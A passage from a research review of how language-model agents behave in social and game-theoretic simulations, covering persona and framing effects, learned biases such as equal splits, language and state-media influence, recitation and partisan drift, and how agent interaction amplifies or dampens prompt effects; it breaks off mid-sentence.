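Within a single story, the persona affected how agents behaved. In the disease game, one model's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the persona from 16 features of behaviour. When trained and tested on the same story, it was right 31.9% of the time, about three times the 10% expected from guessing. Its accuracy fell to 10.4% when it was tested on a different story from the one it was trained on.

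That near-chance result probably exaggerates how much of the persona disappears. After training on the IT game, where agents rarely talk, the classifier labelled 96.7% of the disease sessions as the "social collaborative" persona. Most agents talk more in the disease game, so nearly all looked sociable by the IT game's standards. Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by measuring each persona against the average for its own story. Their consistency index is the average correlation between a persona's adjusted profiles in different stories. Five of the ten personas had a positive index on all three models. The "social collaborative" persona averaged 0.44, while a "big picture" persona averaged −0.13.

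Personas seemed to carry over into behaviour better when their descriptions named something the agent could do. To test this, Wang and colleagues rewrote the sociable persona without its concrete action words, so that "Strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion" became "Values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". They ran 63 sessions with each version on GPT-4o, and the index fell from 0.22 with the original to 0.01 with the rewrite, the 95% reduction that the paper emphasises.

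The experiment supports the idea, but the rewrite is also much harder to understand, which may have caused some of the drop. The score of a second persona, which aimed to examine every source once, fell from 0.86 to 0.37 after a similar rewrite. That persona had scored about 0 with the same model in the main experiment, which suggests that the index is unstable. The practical advice is still sensible. If an agent has to work in several settings, "read the documents before deciding" is a safer instruction than "be thorough".

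LLaMA-3.1-70B and GPT-4o date from 2024 and GPT-OSS-120B from 2025, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current models.

### Two descriptions of one vote

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests newer and more varied models, changing how a single choice is described. Everyone votes for A or B. In the first version, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half choose B. The second version says that if more than half choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than half choose B, everyone survives.

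Wang and Zhang tested each version on 82 models from 11 families, 20 times per model, at temperature 0.1. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second. Every valid reply from Claude models was A with the first version and B with the second. Mistral models went from choosing B in 0% of trials to 100%. DeepSeek models moved only from 25% to 35%, but only three were tested.

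The two prompts have almost the same payoffs but don't state the same facts. The first guarantees that A is safe, while the second leaves the reader to work this out. The second also omits that the voters are all of humanity and what happens in an exact tie. Many models may have chosen B in the second version without noticing that A could never kill them. An exploratory comparison fits this explanation. In the second version, B made up 81% of replies without visible reasoning and 25% of those with it. However, the two groups of replies may come from different models, so reasoning alone may not explain the gap.

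The 3,280 responses also provide less evidence than 3,280 independent responses would, because repeated answers from one model are often the same at such a low temperature. The experiment also used only one pair of prompts. It is strong evidence that this pair produces a large shift in many models, but it can't show how often other rewordings would do the same. Wang and Zhang suggest that isolation makes the effect larger, but they didn't test agents that could communicate.

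### Identities against payoffs

An agent's role and its payoffs sometimes favour different actions. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) studies this conflict in a game with four agents: an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each makes one choice, such as whether to pollute or whether to regulate. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the four environmentally harmful actions together form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by changing only its own action. In the other 41, the four green actions form one.

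Agents either had a persona or did not, and they either saw the full table of payoffs or had to infer the incentives from a story. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B agents jointly reached an equilibrium:

| | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs visible | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful equilibrium scenarios | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
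| Green equilibrium scenarios | 89% | 75% | 96% | 17% |

In the harmful scenarios, a smaller Qwen model reached the equilibrium 65% of the time without personas and with visible payoffs, while Llama-8B and Mistral-7B did not reach it in any condition. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress behaviour that follows the payoffs.

The experiment doesn't isolate the persona, though. Agents without one were told that they were players in a strategic game and given the instruction "Choose an action based on the payoff information provided". When the payoffs were visible, these agents were also told to look for a Nash equilibrium. The instructions to play strategically, rather than the lack of a persona, could account for much of the 90-point difference.

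The outcome measure is also strict, because a group succeeds only if all four agents choose the equilibrium action. If each agent did so 80% of the time independently, the group would succeed in 41% of games (0.8⁴), and a single activist who always campaigns would reduce the rate to zero. A group rate near 0% therefore doesn't mean that every agent ignored its payoffs. In one of the paper's examples, an industrialist with a persona and visible payoffs chose to pollute because polluting had the higher payoff.

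The green scenarios raise further doubt about whether the model was following its payoffs. The payoffs in these scenarios support the green equilibrium, so an agent that followed them should have reached it often. Yet Qwen2.5-32B reached it far less often once it could see the payoffs and had no persona. The instruction to be strategic may have made the model act selfishly regardless of the payoffs, or the model may have been unable to work through a table of 16 outcomes. The second explanation is a serious possibility because all four models are small and old by current standards.

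The study's claim that roles can matter as much as incentives is plausible, but we can't tell from its design how much of the effect is due to the role.

### When an agent should behave differently

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) offer a strict standard in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They divide a prompt into x, the features that affect the payoffs, and z, everything else. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of money and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing, x includes the amount of money and z includes whether the proposer's name is "Player A" or "Employee 47". If there is one best way to act for each x, an agent that always acts that way will do the same thing whatever z is.

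To measure departures from this standard, Dong and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts an agent's actions from x under some wordings, then compared its predictions for a new wording with those of a model fitted directly to that wording. Across seven economic games, the transferred predictions were often worse, although the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did better than the other language models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), however, reports that recasting games as a chief executive's financial decisions did not change the main findings about how models judge their opponents.

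Dong and colleagues' standard is too strict for some social situations, because a label can carry information that the payoff table leaves out. "Employee 47" implies a colleague, and people often treat colleagues differently from strangers. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) cites an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross in which people cooperated at different rates in the same Prisoner's Dilemma depending on whether it had a community or a market label. The label suggests what the other player will do, so a player who likes to return cooperation has a reason to respond to it. Similarly, choosing B in the threshold vote is safe only if enough others choose it, so a description that everyone reads can reasonably change what each voter expects the others to do.

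A story can also bring in people who don't appear in the payoffs. Models in *GT-HarmBench* (2026) chose the selfish equilibrium in about 91% of 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas that contained only payoffs, and adding context made them more cooperative. If the context describes harm to outsiders, cooperating is not a mistake, even though it scores badly against the payoff table.

Whether a habit helps the agent is a separate test. In Wang and colleagues' IT game, agents that read more were more successful on all three models, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.35. Reading the logs first looks like a good habit there, whatever its origin. The typical actions in the other stories often went with lower success:

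| Story and typical action | LLaMA-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak: talking | +0.18 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Diamond theft: testing | −0.14 | +0.04 | −0.25 |

These results are more mixed than the paper's summary, which describes the typical actions as negatively associated with success in two of three domains. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because an agent that is already stuck may talk to more people. But where talking does waste turns, talking because the story is medical is a fault in the agent, even if a doctor would behave similarly in a real outbreak.

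A change of layout is easier to judge because it should not affect behaviour. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel, 2026) uses the term selective robustness for behaviour that stays the same when only the presentation changes and moves in a direction chosen beforehand when a relevant fact changes. Both requirements are needed because an agent that always picks the same action would meet the first even if it ignored its situation.

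In a pilot by Greiche and colleagues, an agent manages emergency supplies for one hospital and decides whether to transfer a batch to another. The payoffs are always the same, but the hospitals belong either to a shared regional arrangement or to separate local ones. The pilot presented each situation in four forms: two prose versions, a bulleted list and a table. Once the prompt explained how the arrangement applied to the decision, both models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, were much more likely to transfer supplies under the regional arrangement, as expected. Sol's answers also became more stable across the four forms, but Terra's did not. In one local condition, Terra transferred supplies with a probability of 89.9% under one prose version and at most 0.9% under the other three forms.

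That looks like arbitrary sensitivity, although no independent readers checked that the four forms meant the same thing, and the pilot covers only one scenario. An agent could also pass both tests and still not be a good substitute for a person. Greiche and colleagues point out that an agent that always transfers under the regional arrangement and never under the local one changes its behavior in the right direction, but real managers might be only slightly more willing to share under the regional one.

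## What learned biases do models bring into simulations?

Rewording a prompt can change an agent's average behaviour, but some biases persist through every rewording and run. An agent may split money equally, praise a government or talk like a stereotype because of what the model learned in training.

A model can pick up a bias during pretraining, when it learns to predict text. If most stories about sharing money end in an equal split, the model is likely to end a new one the same way. It can also pick up a bias during post-training, the stage that follows. If raters reward kindness and caution, the model may stay kind and cautious even when it plays a ruthless negotiator. A model can also appear biased because of how the options are presented, if it favours whichever one comes first or has a certain label.

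Researchers can see what post-training contributes by giving the same game to an assistant and to its base model, which has only been pretrained. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so both versions should get the game as a text to complete, such as a transcript that stops just before a participant's choice. Researchers can look for the influence of pretraining text by asking one model the same question in several languages, because a prompt in Vietnamese, for example, draws more heavily on Vietnamese text. This comparison is harder to interpret, because a translation may change the meaning and post-training may work less well in some languages.

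Menu effects are the easiest biases to detect, because researchers can reorder the options. Suppose an agent cooperates in 70% of runs when "cooperate" comes first and in 50% when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, it cooperates in 60% of runs, and position shifts that by 10 points either way. A researcher who used only one order would report 70% or 50% and see no sign of the effect. Labels may also bias choices. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) describes a game of rock-paper-scissors with recoded moves, in case models pick "1" more often than "2" or "3", or favour one of the usual names.

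### Equal splits in the dictator game

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result, so a purely selfish dictator keeps everything. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight language models play the game. They cite a review of human experiments that found people give away about 28% on average.

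They wanted a result that didn't depend on one choice of words, so they wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions by hand and ran each version ten times at temperature 1.0. If σ_w is the standard deviation between wordings and σ_r is the standard deviation between runs of one wording, the variance of the overall average is

σ_w²/10 + σ_r²/100

With 100 runs of a single wording, the first term would be the whole of σ_w², however typical or odd that wording was.

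Einwiller and colleagues then separately varied the amount, the unit (including bitcoin, litres of water and kilograms of rice) and the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message. They tested eight versions of each. Four of the system prompts were empty or very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant." The other four were long prompts from real products (DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini).

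Most models usually split the money equally, whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. An equal split gives away about 22 percentage points more than people do on average. When models departed from it, they were usually even more generous. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, while Qwen favoured itself more often than the others did. Claude and DeepSeek rarely moved from 50/50. Gemini was erratic, and gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people become less generous.

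The short system prompts made little difference to most models, but the long prompts from DeepSeek and Grok made several models markedly more generous. Claude's had no large effect. The paper inconsistently lists Llama both among the models that shifted and among those that didn't. Even so, the results suggest that a model tested with a one-line system prompt may behave differently inside a commercial product.

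The models were mostly small ones from 2024 and 2025, and each converted its own free-text answers into numbers, which could introduce errors. A more serious problem is that a language model has no use for ten dollars and loses nothing by giving half away, so the game may measure which answer sounds proper more than generosity. Einwiller and colleagues mention this possibility alongside biases from training and a lack of self-interest, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Llama, Qwen and Mixtral, all among the eight models tested, have public base versions that could be used for comparison. If the base versions gave away about 28% and the assistants 50%, post-training would be the likely cause of the difference.

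### Why more runs don't reveal a shared bias

Repeating the game would not have exposed this leaning. Write the result of run i as

Yᵢ = r + b + eᵢ

where r is the reference value, b is the model's bias and eᵢ is the chance variation in that run. The average of n independent runs is r + b plus an error with variance σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. As n grows, the error shrinks and b stays exactly where it was.

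If an agent gives away 50% on average and its runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, 100 runs produce a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 52%. With 10,000 runs, the interval narrows to about 49.8% to 50.2%. The extra runs make the estimate more precise, but it is still 22 points away from the human average.

Adding agents has the same limitation. A thousand simulated citizens who all run on one model share any bias that their role descriptions don't remove. Using several models helps only if their biases differ. In the dictator game, most of the eight models leaned towards an equal split, so averaging over them would have kept that leaning. Detecting b requires a comparison with an outside reference, such as the human average.

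### The language of the prompt

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, compared English and Vietnamese prompts in a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, three agents decide whether to put 10 points into a common pool. The software multiplies the pool by a factor r and divides it equally among all three, so agent i earns

πᵢ = r × (total contributions)/3 − (own contribution)

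With r = 2.9, an agent that contributes 10 points gets back only 9.67 of them, so keeping the points always earns slightly more. But if all three agents contribute, each gains 19 points, compared with none if nobody contributes. With r = 1.1, each gains only 1 point when all three contribute.

Agents with a cooperative personality contributed more often in English than in Vietnamese, by up to 29 percentage points. The gap was largest for GPT-4o, smaller for Claude 3.5 Haiku and close to zero for Mistral Large. Agents with a selfish personality contributed in about 2% of cases or fewer with all three models and in both languages.

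Huynh and colleagues suggest that English prompts may evoke norms of fairness while Vietnamese ones may encourage caution or profit-seeking. The evidence for this is weak. The published averages for GPT-4o, which has the largest gap, come from only six runs. The prompt also told every agent, including the cooperative ones, to maximise its own payoff, so the prompt's language may have affected how the model resolved a contradiction in its instructions.

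The same paper's results for the Prisoner's Dilemma don't support a stable cultural explanation either. The main text names Vietnamese as one of the languages that most encourage constant defection, but the appendix reports the most unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese and the most constant defection in English. Claude also seemed to misunderstand the size of the payoffs in some Vietnamese games. Defection was always "Option A", so a habit of choosing A would have counted as hostility. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma generally received lower penalties in English. These results suggest that language can shift cooperation considerably, in a direction that is hard to predict.

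Researchers have traced one language effect back to the training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied news that the Chinese government scripts or curates. They found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, contained text that closely matched this news, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material in place.

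Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by giving Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of the remaining web text. Every version then got the same kind of post-training in English, so differences between them must come from the added documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two sets had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model agreed that it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy.

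Outsiders can't repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-3.5's answers. They asked it political questions in Chinese and in English, translated each pair of answers into one language, and asked nine people which answer was more favourable to the Chinese government. The raters picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time, so Chinese prompts don't simply make the model more positive about everything.

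The pattern extended to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press is less free, models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. The comparison between countries is only a correlation, but together with the pretraining experiment it makes a strong case. Waight and colleagues replicated the commercial and international comparisons with newer models.

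Smaller languages may be more exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. It also shows that state media can influence a model's answers through the articles it retrieves, so an agent with a search tool could pick up a slant during the simulation.

These experiments only tested how models answer questions. An agent playing a minister might describe the government's record more warmly in Chinese than in English, but the experiments don't show that it would choose different policies. Some researchers also suspect that training text makes models escalate in wargames, and supporting that claim requires evidence about the actions models take.

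### Recitation

A model may also repeat the standard answer it learned for a familiar problem, even after someone has changed the problem. This is called recitation, and it matters for simulations because researchers often use famous games.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested for it with 11 tasks whose usual rules they altered. One task was addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. The sum 35 + 46 is 81 in ordinary arithmetic and 82 in base 9, although the procedure of adding columns and carrying is the same. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that counts from 1 instead of 0, and a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped.

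A model could fail such a task because it hadn't understood the new rule. Wu, Qiu and colleagues therefore added simple comprehension checks, such as asking for the number that follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did much worse under the altered rules than under the normal ones. The other three models also did worse under the altered rules. Models were more accurate in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, as one would expect if they rely on familiar examples.

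However, models mostly did better than chance under the new rules, and models that did well on the normal version of a task tended to do better on the altered one. Wu, Qiu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. Some altered tasks may also be harder for anyone.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, avoided that last problem by making their task easier. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of the horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and there is nothing to explain except that Monday comes three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 100 people answered 30 such pairs:

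| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| People | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

Models looked for a trick in about half of their answers to the altered riddles. Memorization seems to be part of the reason. When a model could complete a riddle almost word for word from its first 40%, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version.

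The models answered without extended reasoning, which might have helped them notice the change. Reasoning does not always prevent this failure, though. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made small changes to school-level problems and found that scores often fell by more than 60%, even for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high. Those models are old now, and in the riddle experiment Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped looking for a trick on most of the altered items, so recitation is not inevitable.

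A model that appears to reason strategically in a game may be repeating a familiar answer. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024) describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which paper beating rock pays $2 and the other wins pay $1. The best defence is to play scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each. One model gave much the same answer as it did for the classic game, which was to play each move a third of the time. Against a player who chose each move equally often, an opponent who always played paper would win $2 a third of the time and lose $1 a third of the time, for an average profit of 33 cents a round.

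A common precaution is to hide the name of the game. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), agents chose between blue and yellow, and the prompt didn't mention prisoners. But a model may still recognise the game from its payoffs. A stronger check is to change the payoffs so that the best move changes. In the standard game from the first section, if the reward for exploiting a cooperator drops from 5 points to 2, cooperating becomes the best reply to a cooperator. An agent that still defects against a reliable cooperator, and explains that defection always scores higher, is repeating the standard analysis instead of using the new payoffs.

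### Simulated partisans who drift

Role descriptions are supposed to override a model's own leanings. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) tested whether these descriptions do so throughout a conversation. They generated 40 Republican and 40 Democratic characters and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third participant was told only "You are an American", and the researchers used its opinions to measure the model's own.

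Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated the severity of the problem from 0 to 10. The ratings stayed out of the conversation history, so they couldn't influence later replies. Taubenfeld and colleagues ran each debate 40 times with different characters, mostly on GPT-3.5.

The agent playing an American without a party kept its position, and the partisan agents moved towards it. When its position was close to one party's view, the other party's agent moved the most. When it was in the middle, both partisans moved to the middle. The partisans also drifted when the agent without a party was absent, so they weren't just giving in to a majority. Even two Republican agents became more moderate when they talked to each other, whereas people in like-minded groups often become more extreme.

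General agreeableness can't easily explain why one of two opponents does most of the moving, or why Republicans who already agree with each other become more moderate, though it could explain why opponents meet in the middle. Taubenfeld and colleagues found stronger evidence of learned bias by changing the model itself. They had a partisan agent answer 100 political questions 20 times each, then trained the open model Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers. Agents running on the altered model drifted towards its new views, even though their role descriptions hadn't changed.

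These are small, old models, but *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry, in which the Republican agent gradually moved towards the neutral one while the Democrat and neutral agents stayed about where they were. The group's make-up also affected opinions in that study, which a model's own leaning can't fully explain. The drift is a serious problem for studies of persuasion, because an agent's opinion may change in response to a good argument or because the agent is losing its assigned role.

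### Personas that flatten a group

A model given a persona can also misrepresent the people it describes from the first reply. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 identities, such as Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The study tested whether a model assigned an identity answered more like the people who had it or the people imitating it.

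Language models asked to play a member of a demographic group often answer more like outsiders imitating that group than like its members. When four models were asked what it is like to have impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons, which used six measures of similarity. For White personas, the count was 23 of 24. When asked about immigration, GPT-4 in the role of someone with impaired vision mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. One proposed explanation is that people rarely state their identity when they write, so text that names a group is often written by people outside it. Replacing the group label with a name typical of the group, such as Darnell Pierre, made the answers of Black personas more realistic but didn't remove the problem.

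Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also argue that training flattens groups, meaning that it erases differences between their members, because it rewards a model for producing the more likely text. That argument is incomplete. Suppose 70% of a group's writing supports a policy and 30% opposes it. If a model gives support a probability of q, its average training penalty is

−0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

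If 70% of the training text expresses one view and 30% expresses another, a model that gives the majority view probability q has an expected log loss of 0.61 nats at q = 0.7 and 0.93 at q = 0.95, so training penalises exaggerating the majority view. A perfectly trained model sampled at temperature 1 would reproduce the 70/30 split. Post-training may be the more important cause of lost variety, because it favours the answer that raters prefer over a representative spread of answers. Comparing base models with assistants would test this.

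Simulated agents often vary less in their behaviour than people do. Wu, Peng and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half had assessed how much agents' behaviour varied. Most of those that did reported less variety than among people.

Losing variation between people can reverse a simulation's result. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to join a protest, and each joins once a certain number of others have. If those thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person joins unprompted, which brings in the second, then the third, until all 100 are protesting. If everyone instead has a threshold of 50, nobody joins, even though the average threshold is almost the same.

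### A human bias that models reproduced

Learned biases can also make a simulation more realistic when people share them. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, studied status quo bias, the tendency to stay with what one already has. In an experiment with 1,100 people, a chatbot presented choices about a safety budget, an investment and a university job. When a 60/40 division of the budget was the current policy, 51% of people chose it, but only 14% did when the alternative was the current policy. People showed a similar bias about the job and no significant bias about the investment, whether the preceding conversation was easy or demanding.

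Pilli and Nallur then gave models each participant's demographic details and the conversation up to the choice. With no guidance beyond "You are a participant in a research study", GPT-4.1 showed the bias in all four conditions where people had shown it and in neither of the other two. Telling the model to be prone to bias made it less accurate, because it then also showed a strong bias about the investment.

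Models can show the same bias as people, but often to a different degree. Pilli and Nallur measured the gap between two proportions with Cohen's h, which is 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂) and can't exceed π (about 3.14). For the job after an easy conversation, h was 0.46 for people and 2.78 for GPT-4.1, about the gap between 100% and 3%. The temperature was 0, so agents with similar prompts probably gave nearly identical answers. With the same minimal prompt, the newer GPT-5 didn't match people's pattern, although its smaller version did.

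GPT-4.1 was also just moderately good at predicting a particular person's choices, and replacing that person's side of the conversation with random text made its predictions only slightly worse. It had apparently learned how people in general respond to these scenarios. They come from a famous experiment that other researchers have repeated, so it may even have learned the published results. Testing it on a newly written choice, with new human data, would show whether the bias extends to situations that can't have been in its training data.

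## How does interaction between agents enlarge or reduce these effects?

Most of the biases and prompt effects described so far appeared in agents answering alone. When several agents share a simulation, each agent's output becomes part of the others' input. A small difference in one agent's behaviour can then spread through the group or disappear within a few rounds.

### Feedback between two agents

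Suppose a new persona layout makes an agent defect in the first round of a Prisoner's Dilemma when it would otherwise have cooperated. The scaffold adds the defection to the history in the second agent's prompt for round two. If the second agent retaliates, that defection appears in the first agent's prompt for round three, and the two may defect for the rest of the game. If the second agent cooperates anyway, the first may go back to cooperating, and by round ten the history would differ by a single line from the one produced with the old layout.

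The outcome depends on how strongly each agent responds to the other. Let q_C be the probability that an agent cooperates after the other has cooperated, and q_D the probability that it cooperates after the other has defected. For two identical agents that respond only to the last move, the probability of cooperation changes from round to round as

p₍ₜ₊₁₎ = q_D + r × pₜ, where r = q_C − q_D

Suppose two agents each cooperate with probability q_C if the other cooperated in the previous round, and with probability q_D if it defected. Over many rounds, their cooperation rate settles at q_D/(1 − r), where r = q_C − q_D, as long as r lies between −1 and 1. With q_D = 0.1 and q_C = 0.8, the agents end up cooperating a third of the time. If a change of wording raises both probabilities by 5 percentage points, an agent's cooperation rises by 5 points against an opponent that ignores its moves. Between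 two such agents, cooperation rises from 33% to 50%, because each agent's extra cooperation draws more cooperation from the other.

Feedback can also shrink an effect. An agent that exploits cooperators has a negative r, and with r = −0.5 the 5 points become 3.3. An effect can disappear when cooperation reaches 100%. If agents always return cooperation (q_C = 1), two of them will eventually cooperate in every round whether q_D is 0.2 or 0.6, but the difference would show immediately against an opponent who always defects.

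### Amplification and attenuation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how interaction changes an agent's sensitivity to its prompt. An agent played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against each of four fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The researchers then had two agents with the same model and persona play each other. They ran every condition 30 times.

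For any change to the prompt, S_fixed is the size of the resulting change in the cooperation rate, averaged over the four fixed opponents. S_LLM is the size of the change when two agents play each other. The measure of interest is the difference:

A = S_LLM − S_fixed

A positive A means that interaction amplified the effect, and a negative A means that interaction attenuated it.

The persona described a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. It appeared as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. The table below gives the results for two changes of layout in four model families:

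| | Paragraph to list: S_fixed | S_LLM | A | Paragraph to table: S_fixed | S_LLM | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.752 | +0.481 | 0.589 | 0.012 | −0.578 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.777 | +0.462 | 0.429 | 0.143 | −0.286 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.070 | 0.357 | +0.287 | 0.074 | 0.360 | +0.286 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.101 | 0.013 | −0.088 | 0.055 | 0.077 | +0.022 |

The paper's summary emphasises the change from paragraph to list, whose effect was amplified by interaction in three model families and reduced in DeepSeek. Interaction also reduced the effect of changing the paragraph to a table in GPT-5.2, whose behaviour changed by 59 points against fixed opponents but by only 1 point between two agents. This looks like the ceiling effect, since pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated about 97% of the time with the table too.

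The full results cover 48 combinations of a model and a prompt change, including changes to the description of the game and the format of the history. Interaction enlarged the effect in 9 of them, reduced it in 15, and made no detectable difference in 24. These comparisons overlap, and Ye and colleagues didn't correct the intervals for the number of tests. Even so, the counts don't support a general rule that interaction makes agents more sensitive, though some of the largest effects were among those it enlarged. In an earlier paper by Ye and colleagues, the largest shift was 76 points in one model, and the same prompt change shifted another model by 1 point.

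The paragraph and the list differ slightly in wording, so layout may not explain the whole gap between them. But the list and the table contain the same four phrases, and the results for GPT-5.2 pairs still differed by 74 points between them.

It is less clear that A isolates the effect of interaction, because changing the opponent also changed the instructions. Agents facing a fixed strategy were told that their opponent "follows a fixed external policy". Agents facing each other were told that the opponent was another model "with the same prompt framing", which could lead them to expect it to make the same choice and give them a reason to cooperate. Tit-for-tat also complicates the comparison because it responds to the agent's moves, so S_fixed already includes some feedback. A cleaner test would record one agent's moves from a two-agent game and replay them to a new agent that receives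 the two-agent prompt.

The results also suggest that interaction can increase run-to-run variance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's 75.2-point drop is 62.0 to 88.3, which implies a standard deviation of about 35 points across the 30 pairs of runs. Since nearly every game with the paragraph was fully cooperative, most of that spread must come from the games with the list. In most of those games, the agents probably fell into mutual defection early, while in a few they settled into cooperation. If so, hardly any game had a cooperation rate near the 23% average.

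### From one reply to a whole network

In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues simulated a social network with 100 agents over 15 rounds. Each agent had a fixed opinion on AI regulation, from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. In each round, the active agents received recent posts from their neighbours and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers wrote the personas either as bullet points or as prose and measured whether agents mostly interacted with others who shared their opinion, as in an echo chamber.

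Their main measure, stance assortativity, is

(H − E)/(1 − E)

where H is the share of reposts and replies that stay within an opinion group, and E is the share one would expect from how often each group sends and receives them. It is 1 if agents interact only with their own group and 0 if opinion makes no difference.

With GPT-5.2, agents chose the same type of action under both persona formats 99.7% of the time, but they replied to or reposted the same author only 55.1% of the time. The 55.1% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two runs with the same format would agree, and it counts cases where neither agent chose a target as disagreements. The direction of the change is better evidence, as prose personas raised the share of interactions aimed at other opinion groups by 5.15 percentage points, and assortativity was 0.194 lower by round 15.

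For comparison, raising each agent's probability of being active in a round from 0.3 to 0.5 changed GPT-5.2's assortativity by 0.068. Changing the layout of the personas therefore had almost three times the effect of a real change in how the simulated network operated.

Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted in the same direction as GPT-5.2 but by much less, and Claude Haiku 4.5's assortativity hardly changed. DeepSeek V4 Flash agents kept more of their interactions within their own group when the personas were written in prose, but their assortativity did not change significantly, probably because some groups attracted more replies from everyone.

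The agents' opinions were fixed, so the experiment can't show whether persona layout would make a simulated public more polarised. It also doesn't prove that the changed replies caused the changed network, although the network consists only of reposts and replies. Ye and colleagues use both experiments to argue for systematic audits of choices such as persona layout.

### Group biases among apparently neutral agents

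Interaction can also produce a bias that a test of single agents would miss. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list that usually contained ten single letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five interactions in its prompt but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

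Groups of agents came to agree on a single letter as a name, whichever of four models they ran on (Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama). Because the letters were interchangeable and listed in random order, groups should have settled on each one equally often over repeated runs. Instead, they settled on some letters much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models.

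To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to the letters Q and M and traced the choices of Llama-3.1-70B. With an empty memory, agents chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After one interaction they almost always repeated a name that had matched and switched after a mismatch, so the overall share of M was still about even, at 48.7%. The bias appeared in the third interaction:

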